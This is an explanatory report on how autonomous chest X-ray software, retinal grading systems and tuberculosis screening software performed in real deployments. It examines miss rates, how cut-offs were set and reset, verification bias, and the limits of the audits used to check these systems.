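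| | X-rays | Share of all X-rays | Share of cleared X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the program | 12,422 | 20% | 100% |
| Cleared, but with a report labelled abnormal | about 750 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Left after removing 412 labelling errors | about 340 | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Clinically significant misses | 31 | 0.05% | 0.25% |

The labelling errors arose because a language-processing program had sorted the radiologists' reports into normal and abnormal. The program had misread the report in 412 of the roughly 750 disagreements. Experts reviewed the rest and judged 31 to be clinically significant. The other 310 or so were presumably harmless findings or cases in which the experts agreed with the software.

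The 0.05% is a fair estimate of how many serious misses the software would add across the hospitals' whole workload. For a patient whose X-ray the software has cleared, the risk is five times as high, at 0.25%. Because this estimate rests on only 31 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17% to 0.35%.

The corrections also all went in the software's favour. The language program mislabelled 412 normal reports as abnormal, so it probably mislabelled some abnormal reports as normal too. If the software had also cleared one of those X-rays, its result matched the label and the experts never saw the X-ray. About 11,700 cleared X-rays had reports labelled normal. If 1% of those labels were wrong, there would be 117 misses on top of the 340. The review also could not find abnormalities that both the software and the original radiologist had overlooked.

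Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, ran AI on 25,104 X-rays that radiologists at a general hospital and a cancer centre had already reported. An outside radiologist spent about three seconds on each of the 5,289 disagreements and found 47 X-rays with a clinically relevant finding missing from the report. That is 0.2% of all the X-rays, close to the British software's 0.25% of the X-rays it cleared. The similar rates do not show that the software is as safe as a radiologist on the X-rays it clears. It cleared only the fifth that were easiest for it, while the 0.2% covers difficult X-rays too, and radiologists would probably miss less than 0.2% on the easy ones.

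The trial's main figures pool the five sites, which limits what they can show about transfer. If one site had supplied a tenth of the cleared X-rays and 15 of the 31 serious misses, its miss share for serious findings would have been 1.2%, but the pooled figure would still be 0.25%. Splitting the serious misses by site would reveal little, because with about six per site, chance alone could give one hospital two and another eleven. The 750 disagreements would be a better basis for comparing sites, once someone had corrected the labels.

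### Visa applicants and health checks

Much larger records come from screening healthy people. *Post-deployment performance of a deep learning algorithm* (AlJasmi, Ghonim and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,309,443 X-rays from 33 centres in the United Arab Emirates that examine visa applicants. The centres had used qXR version 2.1 since January 2021, and the study covers the first 18 months. Five of the ten authors work for Qure.ai, which makes qXR.

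qXR cleared 936,478 X-rays (72%), of which radiologists had called 737 abnormal. Its sensitivity was 96.2%, its specificity 72.5% and its NPV 99.92%. The NPV owes most of its height to the applicants, who had a median age of 35. Only 1.5% of their X-rays were abnormal, so a program that cleared everybody would have had an NPV of 98.5%. At the 47% prevalence of the British trial, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a miss share of 4.4% instead of 0.08%.

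Each X-ray was checked against a single radiologist's report, and nobody re-read the X-rays where the software and the report disagreed. The radiologists also seem to have seen the software's results while they worked, since 82% of the 17 who answered a survey agreed that it improved their accuracy. A radiologist who sees that the software has called an X-ray "normal" may look less carefully, and if they miss an abnormality as a result, the software would be credited with a correct clearance.

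The record is large enough to show a clear effect of age. Specificity was 78% in people aged 18 to 35 and 37% in those over 65, while sensitivity was 95.6% in the younger group and 98.3% in the older. The younger group still had a lower miss share (0.06% against 0.3%), as in the invented example of two age groups with one cut-off.

It also shows a cut-off failing in use. In the first half of 2021, qXR missed about 6% of the abnormal X-rays. After the cut-off was adjusted in the middle of that year, it missed 2.4%, and specificity fell from 76% to 71%. The NPV rose only from 99.88% to 99.95%. If the centres had monitored only the NPV, they could easily have overlooked that the original cut-off missed more than twice the share of abnormal X-rays that the adjusted one did.

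The Moscow health department ran a comparable experiment from May to September 2024. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* (Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues, 2025) describes how three commercial programs sorted 575,549 chest images from preventive check-ups into "normal" and "not normal". They labelled 54.8% normal. Clinically significant misses made up 0.05% of all the examinations and 0.09% of those labelled normal.

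In *Errors in automated triage of preventive chest scans*, the Moscow group of Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy (2025) took the unusual step of having two experienced radiologists re-examine all 411 known misses, this time with the patients' histories and earlier images. Of these, 290 were clinically significant, including 188 cases of the kind of shadowing that pneumonia causes and 78 small opacities, 12 of which were more than a centimetre across.

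Many of the patients should not have been in the preventive stream, which is meant for healthy people. Of the 188 with missed shadowing, 161 had symptoms of a respiratory infection and crackles or similar sounds in the lungs. One, a 28-year-old, had seen a doctor for a fever and a productive cough. Under the city's logic, such patients need a diagnostic X-ray, which a radiologist reads. Their doctors had sent them for a check-up X-ray instead, so their images went to the programs. A hospital that tested the software on true check-ups would not have foreseen these misses, because they came from how doctors filled in the referral.

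Another 19 of the 188 patients were having a follow-up X-ray during or after treatment, and the software had correctly flagged the earlier image for nine of them. Altogether, 198 of the 290 significant misses had something in the patient's records that could have prompted a closer look. A rule that forwards anyone with symptoms or an earlier abnormal X-ray would catch many of these misses without changing the software. Running a second program on every image cut misses by 31.6%, but the second program also forwards some normal images that the first would have cleared.

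The Moscow group set the three programs for a sensitivity of 100%, but the programs missed 411 abnormal images. The number of serious misses also depends on the city's rules, which class an enlarged heart as insignificant. But four of the nine misses that the Finnish reviewers confirmed were slightly enlarged hearts.

### Hospital patients

Results look very different where most patients are ill. Sridharan, Seah Xin Hui and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World evaluation of an AI triaging system for chest X-rays*, tested Lunit's triage software at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. According to AuntMinnie's *AI performs well triaging lung x-rays in real-world settings*, the 20,944 X-rays came from the emergency department between August and December 2023. The 43 radiologists who reported them did not see the software's results, so their reports are a more independent check than those in the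 Emirates.

The study treats normal as the positive class. Under this report's definitions, sensitivity was 93%, specificity 89% and the miss share 17%, so about one in six of the X-rays that the software called normal was abnormal. (The pooled review lists 299 misses for this study, but the published percentages imply about 1,000.) Only 28.6% of the X-rays were normal. With that mix of X-rays, the British program's sensitivity and specificity would give about the same miss share, but it would clear about 12% of the X-rays, compared with about 30% for Lunit's.

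Sridharan and colleagues conclude that the software performed robustly across ages, sexes and ethnic groups. That may be true for ranking X-rays by urgency, which is what it is sold for, but a hospital could not safely use the same setting to leave X-rays unread.

Researchers at University Hospital Birmingham ran ChestLink retrospectively on X-rays from 2018, rather than in a silent trial. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* gives the results for 82,761 reports from inpatients and outpatients. ChestLink cleared 9,821 X-rays, about 12% of the total. The original reports had described an abnormality in 426 of the cleared X-rays (4.3%), including 15 (0.15%) with a clinically significant one.

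Aditya Kale, who leads the hospital's audits of medical algorithms, described a larger version of the audit in an interview published by Oxipit. The hospital gathered nearly 200,000 chest X-rays from one year, of which 140,000 were of a kind that ChestLink accepts. ChestLink cleared just under 15,000. Kale puts the saving at 10.5% of the workload, but that excludes the roughly 60,000 X-rays that ChestLink could not process. The saving was about 7.5% of all the chest X-rays.

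Kale also gives a disagreement rate of 4%, which fell to 1% after a consultant radiologist reviewed the cases. Kale describes the rate as a share of the 140,000, but it must be a share of the X-rays ChestLink cleared, since 4% of 140,000 would be 5,600, more than a third of all those cleared. As in Britain's silent trial and in Finland, the review covered only X-rays that counted against the software.

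### Two trusts where the software wrote the report

The record closest to real autonomy comes from Somerset and from Calderdale and Huddersfield, the two NHS trusts where Behold.ai's red dot was in live use. Smith and colleagues, who all list Behold.ai as an affiliation, analysed 4,654 X-rays requested by GPs over six weeks in April and May 2023. When red dot cleared an X-ray, it issued a report, and no radiologist at the trust had to read the image.

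One of three independent radiologists still checked each X-ray the software cleared, on average within four hours, and sent the result to the trust. The software therefore shortened the trusts' own reading lists, but the total amount of human reading stayed about the same. In the few hours before the check, a patient's doctor could have acted on the software's "normal" result.

The audit found 36 abnormal X-rays among the 930 that the software had cleared (3.9%). Ten showed long-standing bone changes such as old rib fractures, and nine were poor images, which the definition of normal excludes. The auditors considered none of the 36 clinically significant. By the 3/n rule, finding no clinically significant misses in 930 X-rays is consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.3%, which is no lower than the rate in the five-site silent trial. One radiologist read 84% of the X-rays, so the count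 depends heavily on that person's habits. The auditors also knew that the software had cleared every image, and a reader who expects normal X-rays may find fewer abnormal ones.

The two trusts had nearly identical miss shares, 4.0% and 3.8%, which Smith and colleagues take as a sign that the software is robust to new places and equipment. But each trust had its own cut-off, which Behold.ai had chosen before launch using about 1,000 of that trust's X-rays. For the study, the researchers later adjusted both cut-offs so that each cleared exactly 20% of the X-rays. In live use, the two clearance rates had differed. Some of the training images had also come from these trusts.

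The adjustment may also make the software look better than it was. The auditors had read only the X-rays cleared in live use, so the researchers could lower a cut-off afterwards but had no audit results for the extra X-rays a higher one would have cleared. If they did lower the cut-offs, the live settings cleared more than 20% and probably had a higher miss share than the study reports.

The six records can now stand side by side.

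| Where | Software | Compared with | Cleared | Misses among cleared | Serious misses among cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five NHS sites | Annalise | Radiologists' reports, sorted by a program | 20% | 6% | 0.25% |
| UAE visa centres | qXR | One radiologist, probably aware of the result | 72% | 0.08% | Not assessed |
| Moscow check-ups | Three programs | Expert doctors | 55% | 0.13% | 0.09% |
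| Singapore emergency department | Lunit | Radiologists unaware of the result | about 30% | 17% | Not assessed |
| Two NHS trusts | red dot | Radiologists who saw only cleared X-rays | 20%, set afterwards | 3.9% | 0 of 930 |
| Birmingham | ChestLink | Original reports | 12% | 4% | 0.15% |

The rate of misses among cleared X-rays varies by a factor of about 200, mostly because prevalence and the definition of a miss differ. None of the six records comes from software that worked alone. Radiologists read the cleared X-rays in Britain, Singapore and the Emirates, and presumably in Moscow too, because Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues call for new rules to make autonomous sorting legal.

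### How developers set up the software at a new site

Oxipit describes three stages for introducing ChestLink at a new site, which suggests that the company does not assume the software will transfer unaided. First, ChestLink processes the customer's own past X-rays and reports, sometimes a couple of years' worth. Oxipit estimates what share the software could clear with high certainty and examines possible misses case by case. Next, ChestLink runs in the background while radiologists report as usual, and staff from Oxipit and the hospital review every X-ray that the software classed as normal and the radiologist did not. ChestLink starts to issue reports alone only after this review, with periodic audits.

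Oxipit expects to automate between 15% and 40% of a hospital's chest X-ray reporting. Birmingham's figure was below that range, and a hospital could have learned this only by running the software on its own X-rays.

Behold.ai made a similar admission by setting separate cut-offs for the two trusts, although it had earlier concluded that red dot would work anywhere in the NHS. The X-rays used to calibrate the software for Somerset came from July and August 2021, but it went live there in December 2022, so the calibration would not have reflected any machine upgrade or change in referrals in between. A set of 1,000 X-rays is also too small to establish safety. If the software cleared about 200 of them with no serious miss, the true rate of serious misses among cleared X-rays could still be 1.5%. A set that size is useful for finding a cut-off that clears a sensible share of X-rays, but evidence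 on rare misses has to come from the later stages.

Kale recommends much the same sequence for Birmingham, even after a favourable audit, with a silent trial before any live use. He points out that patients, working practices and disease prevalence differ between British cities such as Birmingham and Glasgow, and that a national roll-out would multiply any error.

### Where software may work alone

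ChestLink has been certified in Europe since 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, but hospitals have been slower to let it do so. In Norway, the Vestre Viken health trust started a pilot of ChestLink in June 2025. According to Oxipit (2025), the software drafts reports on normal X-rays and radiologists check them. The trust says it aims to drop this check once it has documented that doing so is safe. Other hospitals in the region could then adopt the software.

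*Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a programme that began at a Singapore polyclinic in January 2025 and covers 300 to 450 chest X-rays a month. If Lunit's software classifies an X-ray as normal, the patient's doctor may look at it and act without waiting for a radiologist. A radiologist still reports it by the following day. The patient gets a quicker answer and the radiologist's report limits a miss to about a day, but the scheme saves radiologists no time. In Abu Dhabi, a visa-screening centre run by the health company M42 has also tested AI that separates normal from abnormal X-rays.

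Breast screening may be moving faster. According to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, the company Vara received a European certificate in September 2026 for software that reports normal screening mammograms without direct review by a radiologist. The certificate is valid in 32 countries. It lets Vara sell the software for that use, but each screening programme still has to decide whether to rely on it.

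American developers are at an earlier stage. In June 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave "breakthrough" status to an Aidoc program that would draft preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). That status speeds up review but does not authorise sale, and a radiologist must still complete a preliminary report. The FDA cleared Lunit's triage software in 2021, but triage software only changes the order in which radiologists read scans.

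British law rules out unread X-rays mainly because X-rays expose people to radiation. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations require every exposure to have an identified referrer, practitioner and operator, and Nash and colleagues explain that the operator who signs the final report currently has to be human. The regulations also require a clinical evaluation, which covers what the image implies for this patient as well as what it shows. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal, but software that processes only the image has no access to the patient's history or symptoms.

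This is hard to reconcile with Smith and colleagues' statement that red dot can issue a "fully authorised" report. Perhaps the auditing radiologists met the requirement in practice.

Nash and colleagues list other obstacles. Data protection law lets people refuse solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, so a hospital would need a separate route for patients who opt out. It is also unclear who would be responsible for a missed finding. The instructions for most radiology software make the professional who uses it responsible for the decision, but autonomous reporting involves no such person. In a survey by the Royal College of Radiologists, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology and 5% supported autonomous AI.

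### Finding misses that nobody is looking for

Hospitals normally monitor radiologists by comparing two readings of the same image. Nash and colleagues point out that this comparison is no longer possible once nobody reads the cleared X-rays. Even if a patient whose disease was missed returns with symptoms, nobody will discover the error unless they go back to the old X-ray. Hospitals could ask staff to report errors, but staff report few problems with medical devices of any kind.

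The effect of the Emirates cut-off change on sensitivity is known because radiologists had read the X-rays that qXR cleared. If the centres had relied on qXR alone from the first day, the 737 misses would have been recorded as normal, and the record would not show that the early setting missed 6% of the abnormal X-rays.

Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays, but the sample would have to be large to show a change in the rate of serious misses. Suppose the five NHS sites adopted the software and cleared about 12,400 X-rays a year, with serious misses in 0.25% of them. If radiologists read a random 5%, or about 620, they would find one or two serious misses in an average year and none in about one year in five, which is too few to tell whether the rate had doubled. To have an 80% chance of noticing a doubling to 0.5%, they would have to read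 about 3,600, or 29% of the year's total.

Large programmes can detect a change in the miss share more easily. In the Emirates, the software cleared roughly 175,000 X-rays in the second quarter of 2021. A random sample of about 10,000 of them (6%) would probably have been enough to distinguish the miss share before the change of cut-off (0.12%) from the one after it (0.05%). A single hospital would need years to collect that many, and by then the software or the machines would have changed.

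A hospital can get more from a sample by mixing the X-rays into radiologists' ordinary lists without marking them as cleared. This avoids the weakness of the audit at the two trusts, where the readers knew what to expect. It would also help with Nash and colleagues' concern that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees need normal images to learn from. Counting every finding, not just the serious ones, would reveal a change sooner, because ordinary misses in the British trial were about ten times as common as serious ones, even without the labelling errors.

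Later diagnoses are another source of evidence. A hospital could list everyone with newly diagnosed lung cancer, find those with a cleared X-ray in the previous year or two, and have radiologists look at those images again. This takes far less reading than a random sample because it focuses on the people most likely to reveal a serious miss. Kale mentions a related advantage of studying old X-rays: the hospital already knows what happened to the patients. But the method is slow and finds only diseases that somebody eventually diagnoses and records. The list would leave out patients who recovered from a missed pneumonia or moved to another city.

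### Automated grading in diabetic eye screening

Scotland has let software clear images for much longer. People with diabetes there have their retinas photographed regularly, because diabetes can damage the retina's blood vessels and cause blindness. Since the early 2010s, a program called iGradingM has sorted the photographs first, and human graders look at all except those in which it finds no disease.

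This is safer than clearing chest X-rays for two reasons. The software checks for only one disease, which has a fairly well-defined appearance. Everyone it clears is also due back for new photographs in a year or two, unlike a patient who has a chest X-ray for a cough. The damage usually develops slowly, so a later visit will often reveal an early case that the software missed.

Even so, the Scottish software did not transfer to England. Adnan Tufail and colleagues ran it on photographs of about 20,000 people screened in London, and it classed every one of them as diseased or impossible to grade. The cause was probably a difference in how the photographs are taken. Scottish staff take one photograph of each eye, centred on the macula, the area responsible for sharp vision. English staff also take one centred on the optic nerve, which the software was not designed to handle. The software missed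 no disease, because it cleared nobody, but a service that had bought it because of the Scottish results would have saved no work.

Alicja Rudnicka and colleagues published a much larger English evaluation in 2025. They ran eight commercial systems on 1.2 million photographs from about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London, where the population is ethnically very mixed. For disease serious enough to need referral, the products' sensitivity ranged from 84% to 99%. All eight detected more than 95% of the most advanced cases. As with the chest X-ray products in Sheffield, the spread was due to differences in the software rather than the patients.

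## How tuberculosis screening programmes set and reset the cut-off

A tuberculosis programme that buys computer-aided detection (CAD) software must choose a cut-off score for sending people for a sputum test. It can't just copy another programme's cut-off, because the score is not a probability. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, describe a programme in Uganda that screened 52,835 people with qXR version 3.2, which scores X-rays from 0 to 1. Xpert Ultra results were positive for 3% of people who scored between 0.5 and 0.59 and 24% of those who scored 0.9 or more.

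The same score also means different things in different products. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites the comparison of 12 products on South African survey X-rays, where a cut-off of 0.5 gave sensitivities from below 50% to 89.1%. Even one version of a product needs different cut-offs in different places. To reach about 90% sensitivity, CAD4TB version 7 needed a cut-off of 50 in Dhaka's screening centres, 36 in the clinics of the seven-country study, 13 in a national survey in Lesotho and 5 in South African communities.

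Laboratory capacity also limits how low the cut-off can be. If 87 people come for an X-ray each day and the laboratory can run 30 tests, the cut-off has to be high enough to clear about two-thirds of them. This limit may ease. CLP Magazine reports that WHO has for the first time recommended molecular tests that staff can run close to the patient, tongue swabs in place of sputum, and the pooling of several people's sputum. A programme that can test more people can use a lower cut-off and miss fewer cases.

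### Four strategies

The Stop TB Partnership calls the simplest strategy "set and forget". The programme takes a cut-off from the manufacturer, a published study or its own earlier work, and keeps it. The programme needs no local data, but it has to assume that the software will perform as it did in the setting the cut-off came from. Stop TB considers this unlikely, but accepts the strategy as a compromise for programmes without resources. If the assumption is wrong, the programme may never find out, because it collects no data that would show the error.

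In "reactive adjustment", staff start from a borrowed cut-off and move it in small steps when results look bad. They need the score and the sputum result of everyone they test, but little statistical skill. The strategy relies on a bad cut-off causing visible problems, but only one that is too low reliably does so, because it overloads the laboratory within days. When the cut-off is too high, staff send people with tuberculosis home without a test, and the programme has no record of them as patients. Reactive adjustment will therefore tend to push cut-offs upwards.

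Stop TB and Google proposed a more formal version, "iterative threshold score calibration". The programme chooses a target in advance, such as the share of people it tests, the share of tests that are positive, or the sensitivity. It then analyses its data in rounds and moves the cut-off until it meets the target. This takes substantial statistical skill and assumes that the next people screened will resemble the last. The programme can collect sputum from everyone or only from people above the cut-off. If it tests only those above, it can't measure its sensitivity, because it doesn't know how many people below the cut-off have tuberculosis, but it can still measure the other two targets.

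The fourth strategy is a full calibration study. WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (2021) is a toolkit for running one, with a model protocol and an online calculator. Every participant has an X-ray and gives sputum, whatever their CAD score. The calculator then works out the sensitivity, specificity, number of people missed and cost of further tests at each possible cut-off. The method assumes that the participants resemble the people the programme will later screen. Such a study usually fails because it costs too much, and its results go out of date. After a software update, a programme that has kept the X-rays can rescore them and compare the new scores with the old sputum results. If the population changes, it has to recruit new participants.

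CAD4TB's maker offers a smaller calibration study, once only, to programmes that buy the software through the Global Drug Facility, Stop TB's purchasing service. The maker analyses up to 200 local X-rays, 100 from people with tuberculosis and 100 normal ones. If a cut-off flags 90 of the 100 people with tuberculosis, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 82% to 95%. The study will probably overestimate specificity, because normal X-rays don't include the old scars and other lung diseases that cause most false alarms.

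Stop TB notes that only the manufacturer can change the cut-off in the software, so a programme has to ask the company for each adjustment, whichever strategy it follows.

### How many people a calibration study needs

The number of confirmed cases needed to measure sensitivity depends on the sensitivity itself and on the margin of error:

cases = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin².

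For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025, or 138 cases. A sensitivity of 50% would require 384 cases, because results vary most when a case is as likely to be missed as found.

Finding 138 people with tuberculosis is difficult because the programme can't choose them in advance. It has to screen and collect sputum from 27,600 people if 500 in 100,000 have the disease, or 69,000 if 200 in 100,000 do. Halving the margin of error to 2.5 points would quadruple these numbers.

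The toolkit also allows a case-control study using existing records of 138 people with tuberculosis and 138 without. This sample is small, but the records have to represent the people the programme will screen, and existing records mostly describe people who had a reason to be tested.

Stop TB suggests that programmes consider separate cut-offs by age, HIV status, previous tuberculosis and local prevalence. Each group then needs its own 138 cases. If a third of the people with tuberculosis also had HIV, a programme would need about 414 cases in all to measure sensitivity in people with HIV to within 5 percentage points. At a prevalence of 500 cases per 100,000, it would have to screen about 83,000 people.

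### Three cut-offs in Manila

In *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026) describe how Médecins Sans Frontières set a cut-off without a full study. The charity screened people aged 15 and over in Tondo, a poor and very crowded district of Manila, using an X-ray machine on a truck. Tuberculosis is so common there that screening 3,200 people would probably have found the 138 cases needed for a full study. But testing all 3,200 would have taken up the laboratory's whole capacity of 30 tests a day for 107 screening days, or about eight months at the project's three days a week.

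The team began with 641 X-rays taken in the months before it had the software. Its radiologists had sent 224 of the people X-rayed (35%) for a sputum test. The team ran CAD4TB version 7 on the same X-rays, and the 224th highest score was 27.03. With a cut-off of 27, the software would therefore send as many people for testing as the radiologists had, though not necessarily the same people. The team started slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases.

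After two weeks, the software had forwarded 33 of 88 people, or 37.5%, above the laboratory's limit of about 35%. The team raised the cut-off to 28, which would have forwarded 29 of the 88. The evidence for this change was thin, because the limit was about 31 people and an excess of two could easily be chance, but the team's aim was to protect the laboratory, not to estimate accuracy. Many people in Tondo move around for work, for example in the port, and staff feared that slow results would arrive after patients had left. The project also bought two more testing machines.

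Eight months later, the team had enough results to look at the scores just above the cut-off. Of 473 people who scored between 28 and 31 and gave sputum, 7 (1.5%) had tuberculosis. In the next band, from 32 to 35, 12 of 347 (3.5%) did. The team raised the cut-off to 32.

| Cut-off | People screened | Forwarded | Positive sputum tests | Cases found per 100 screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88 | 37.5% | 2 of 32 (6%) | 2.3 |
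| 28 | 7,994 | 32.6% | 392 of 2,585 (15%) | 4.9 |
| 32 | 5,658 | 24.7% | 239 of 1,377 (17%) | 4.2 |

Most of the fall from 4.9 to 4.2 cases per 100 people must have a cause other than the higher cut-off. The rate fell by 14%, but only 2% of the cases found earlier had scored between 28 and 31. The share of people forwarded also fell further than the earlier scores would predict. The people screened after July may have been healthier, and chance may have played a part.

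Carnimeo and colleagues also worked out what other cut-offs would have done with the results collected at 28.

| Cut-off | Sputum tests | Cases found | Tests saved per case lost, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 57 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 30 |
| 60 | 639 | 252 | 10 |

The last column is the useful one for choosing a cut-off. The first increase saved 57 tests for each case it lost, while raising the cut-off from 40 to 60 would have saved only 10. The paper gives 60 as the manufacturer's recommendation, which would have lost 88 of the 340 cases (25.9%). The paper's discussion puts the loss at 15.5%, but that figure covers only the 39 cases lost between 50 and 60.

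Staff grew more confident in the software as they saw these results, although some remained uneasy when it cleared an X-ray on which they could see something. Others accepted the missed cases because they expected people with tuberculosis to come back if their symptoms persisted. This is less reassuring for people without symptoms, who made up 26% of cases in the Philippines' 2016 national survey.

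### People whom nobody tested

The Manila results show how many of the known cases a higher cut-off would miss, but not how many people with tuberculosis scored below 28, because most people who scored that low never gave sputum. Carnimeo and colleagues report sensitivities of 96% at a cut-off of 28 and 97% at 32, but these count only people who scored above the cut-off. Sensitivity cannot rise with the cut-off when it is measured on the same set of people. About 5,400 people scored below 28 during the eight months. The true sensitivity at a cut-off of 28 would be about 99% if 0.1% of them had tuberculosis, and 88% if 1% did.

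This is verification bias, which arises when the result of the test under study influences who gets the reference test. In the extreme case, only people above the cut-off give sputum. The software has then flagged every known case, so its measured sensitivity is 100%, however many cases it missed. Measured specificity is too low if the analysis leaves out healthy people who have no sputum result, as in the study of US-bound migrants.

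Chen and colleagues describe a second Philippine project. Raising qXR's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the share of laboratory tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9%, and the estimated share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10%. As in the first project, most people below the cut-off had no sputum test, so the true shares missed were probably higher.

The Ugandan programme reduced the problem by testing people with much lower scores. It began in June 2022 with a cut-off of 0.5, lowered it to 0.2 after a month, and lowered it again to 0.1 four months later. This was practical because 83% of the people screened scored below 0.1. Of 7,219 people with a valid sputum result, 382 (5.3%) tested positive, including 55 who had scored below 0.5 and would have been missed at the manufacturer's recommended cut-off.

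People who scored below 0.1 were not asked for sputum, so Sung and colleagues had to assume how many of them had tuberculosis. Their main assumption was 0.1%, based on another Ugandan study that had tested everyone. At a cut-off of 0.5, sensitivity is about 86% and specificity about 66% among people with a sputum result. Including the untested people changes these estimates to 79% and 95%. Sung and colleagues also use the choice of who was tested to explain why three evaluations of qXR version 3 found specificities from under 50% to 62% at 90% sensitivity. All three evaluations were in people who had symptoms or an abnormal X-ray.

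The specificity estimate is reliable because almost everyone with a very low score is healthy under any plausible assumption. The sensitivity estimate is much weaker because it depends on how many low-scoring people had tuberculosis. About 38,000 people in the main analysis scored below 0.1. If 0.1% of those able to give sputum had tuberculosis, the software missed roughly 35 cases, compared with about 300 that the programme found. If the rate was 0.3%, the estimated prevalence in Uganda as a whole, the software missed about 100. At that rate, sensitivity at a cut-off of 0.1 falls from 89.9% to 74.5%, and the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.83.

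Whether qXR meets WHO's minimum of 90% sensitivity in Uganda therefore depends on people whom nobody tested. The 0.3% assumption is probably too pessimistic, since people with nearly normal X-rays should have less tuberculosis than the general population. But it is still plausible, because 0.8% of people who scored between 0.1 and 0.19 tested positive. Sputum tests on a random 4,000 of the low scorers, a little over half the number of tests the programme ran, would probably settle the question. About 4 would be positive if the true rate were 0.1%, and about 12 if it were 0.3%.

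### Cut-offs by age and sex

Sung and colleagues also tried separate cut-offs for four groups. They set each cut-off at the score where about 2% of people tested positive, so that finding one more case would take at most about 50 tests. The cut-offs were 0.47 for men under 40, 0.53 for older men, 0.52 for women under 40 and 0.89 for older women. Older people had more abnormal X-rays for reasons other than tuberculosis, and tuberculosis was about four times as common in men as in women, so a given score meant a much lower risk in an older woman than in a young man.

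They compared these cut-offs with a single cut-off of 0.65, which gave the same specificity of 96.1%.

| Assumed share with tuberculosis among people scoring below 0.1 | Sensitivity, one cut-off | Sensitivity, cut-offs by age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 79.0% | 81.0% |
| 0.1% | 75.0% | 76.9% |
| 0.2% | 68.1% | 69.8% |
| 0.3% | 62.2% | 63.8% |

The gain in sensitivity is just under two percentage points, whatever is assumed about the untested people. With about 335 cases in all, that is roughly six more cases found among the 45,758 people analysed. The choice of assumption has a much larger effect, changing sensitivity by 17 points. The p-value for the gain was 0.046. At lower cut-offs, where about 1% of people tested positive, the gain was 1.6 points and not statistically significant.

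Separate cut-offs had looked much better in the programme's early results. *Optimizing implementation of artificial intelligence-informed digital X-ray screening for tuberculosis* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2023) reported that, in the first 15,375 people, separate cut-offs for men and women raised sensitivity from 75.8% to 81.3% at similar specificity. In the full data, separating by sex alone raised it only from 75.0% to 75.9%. Cut-offs chosen on a small group tend to fit chance features of that group. The later analysis also chose and tested its cut-offs on the same people, so even the gain of 1.9 points may shrink in new people.

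With separate cut-offs, more people with tuberculosis get a diagnosis overall than with a single cut-off, but a higher share of the older women who have it may go without one. For example, a woman of 60 who scores 0.8 gets a sputum test under the single cut-off but not under the separate ones.

### A cut-off from a partly tested survey

Many programmes could use national tuberculosis surveys instead of running a new calibration study, because the surveys already include X-rays and sputum results from thousands of people. But surveys usually collect sputum only from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. In *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms*, Vanobberghen, Keter and colleagues (2024) worked out how to use such data. They had data from Lesotho's 2019 survey and needed a CAD4TB version 7 cut-off with more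 than 90% sensitivity for a planned trial.

Of the 17,070 people included, 5,893 had symptoms or an X-ray that looked suspicious to a clinician in the field. Sputum tests gave a clear result for 5,214 of these and found 142 cases, just over the 138 needed for a calibration study. The other 679 had no clear result, for example because they couldn't produce sputum or their culture was contaminated. The 11,177 people with neither symptoms nor a suspicious X-ray were not eligible for a test. Vanobberghen and colleagues compared six ways of handling the people without results. The table gives the accuracy of a cut-off of 13 under each.

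| Treatment of people without a result | Estimated prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them all out | 2.7% | 90.1% | 55.4% |
| Count them all as free of tuberculosis | 0.83% | 90.1% | 74.2% |
| Count the ineligible as free of it, leave out the 679 | 0.87% | 90.1% | 74.9% |
| Count the ineligible as free of it, impute the 679 | 0.89% | 89.7% | 74.2% |
| Impute everyone without a result | 1.1% | 79.2% | 74.3% |
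| Latent class model | 1.2% | 83.2% | 74.9% |

Imputing a missing result means estimating it from the results of people who were tested and were similar in age, sex, symptoms, scores and other recorded details. The researchers did this 80 times, with some randomness each time, and combined the answers. A latent class model treats each person's true state as hidden. It allows for errors in every test, including the sputum tests, and uses all the results together to estimate how likely each person is to have the disease.

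Leaving out everyone without a result is a mistake, because it makes tuberculosis look three times as common as it was and lowers specificity by almost 20 points. The other five methods agree on specificity, but their estimates of sensitivity differ enough to greatly affect the choice of cut-off. Under the first four methods, a cut-off of 13 gives about 90% sensitivity. Under the last two, the cut-off would have to drop to about 3 to reach that sensitivity, and the software would then send 62% of healthy people for a sputum test instead of 26%.

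Vanobberghen and colleagues preferred the fourth method, whose prevalence came closest to their own best estimate of 0.97%. They then used the second for the rest of their work because it gave nearly the same answer and needs no modelling. They rejected imputing results for everyone, since this assumes that untested people have the same risk as tested people with the same recorded details. In Lesotho, the ineligible people went untested because they seemed healthy, so the method probably overestimates the number of cases among them. The latent class model relies on a similar assumption.

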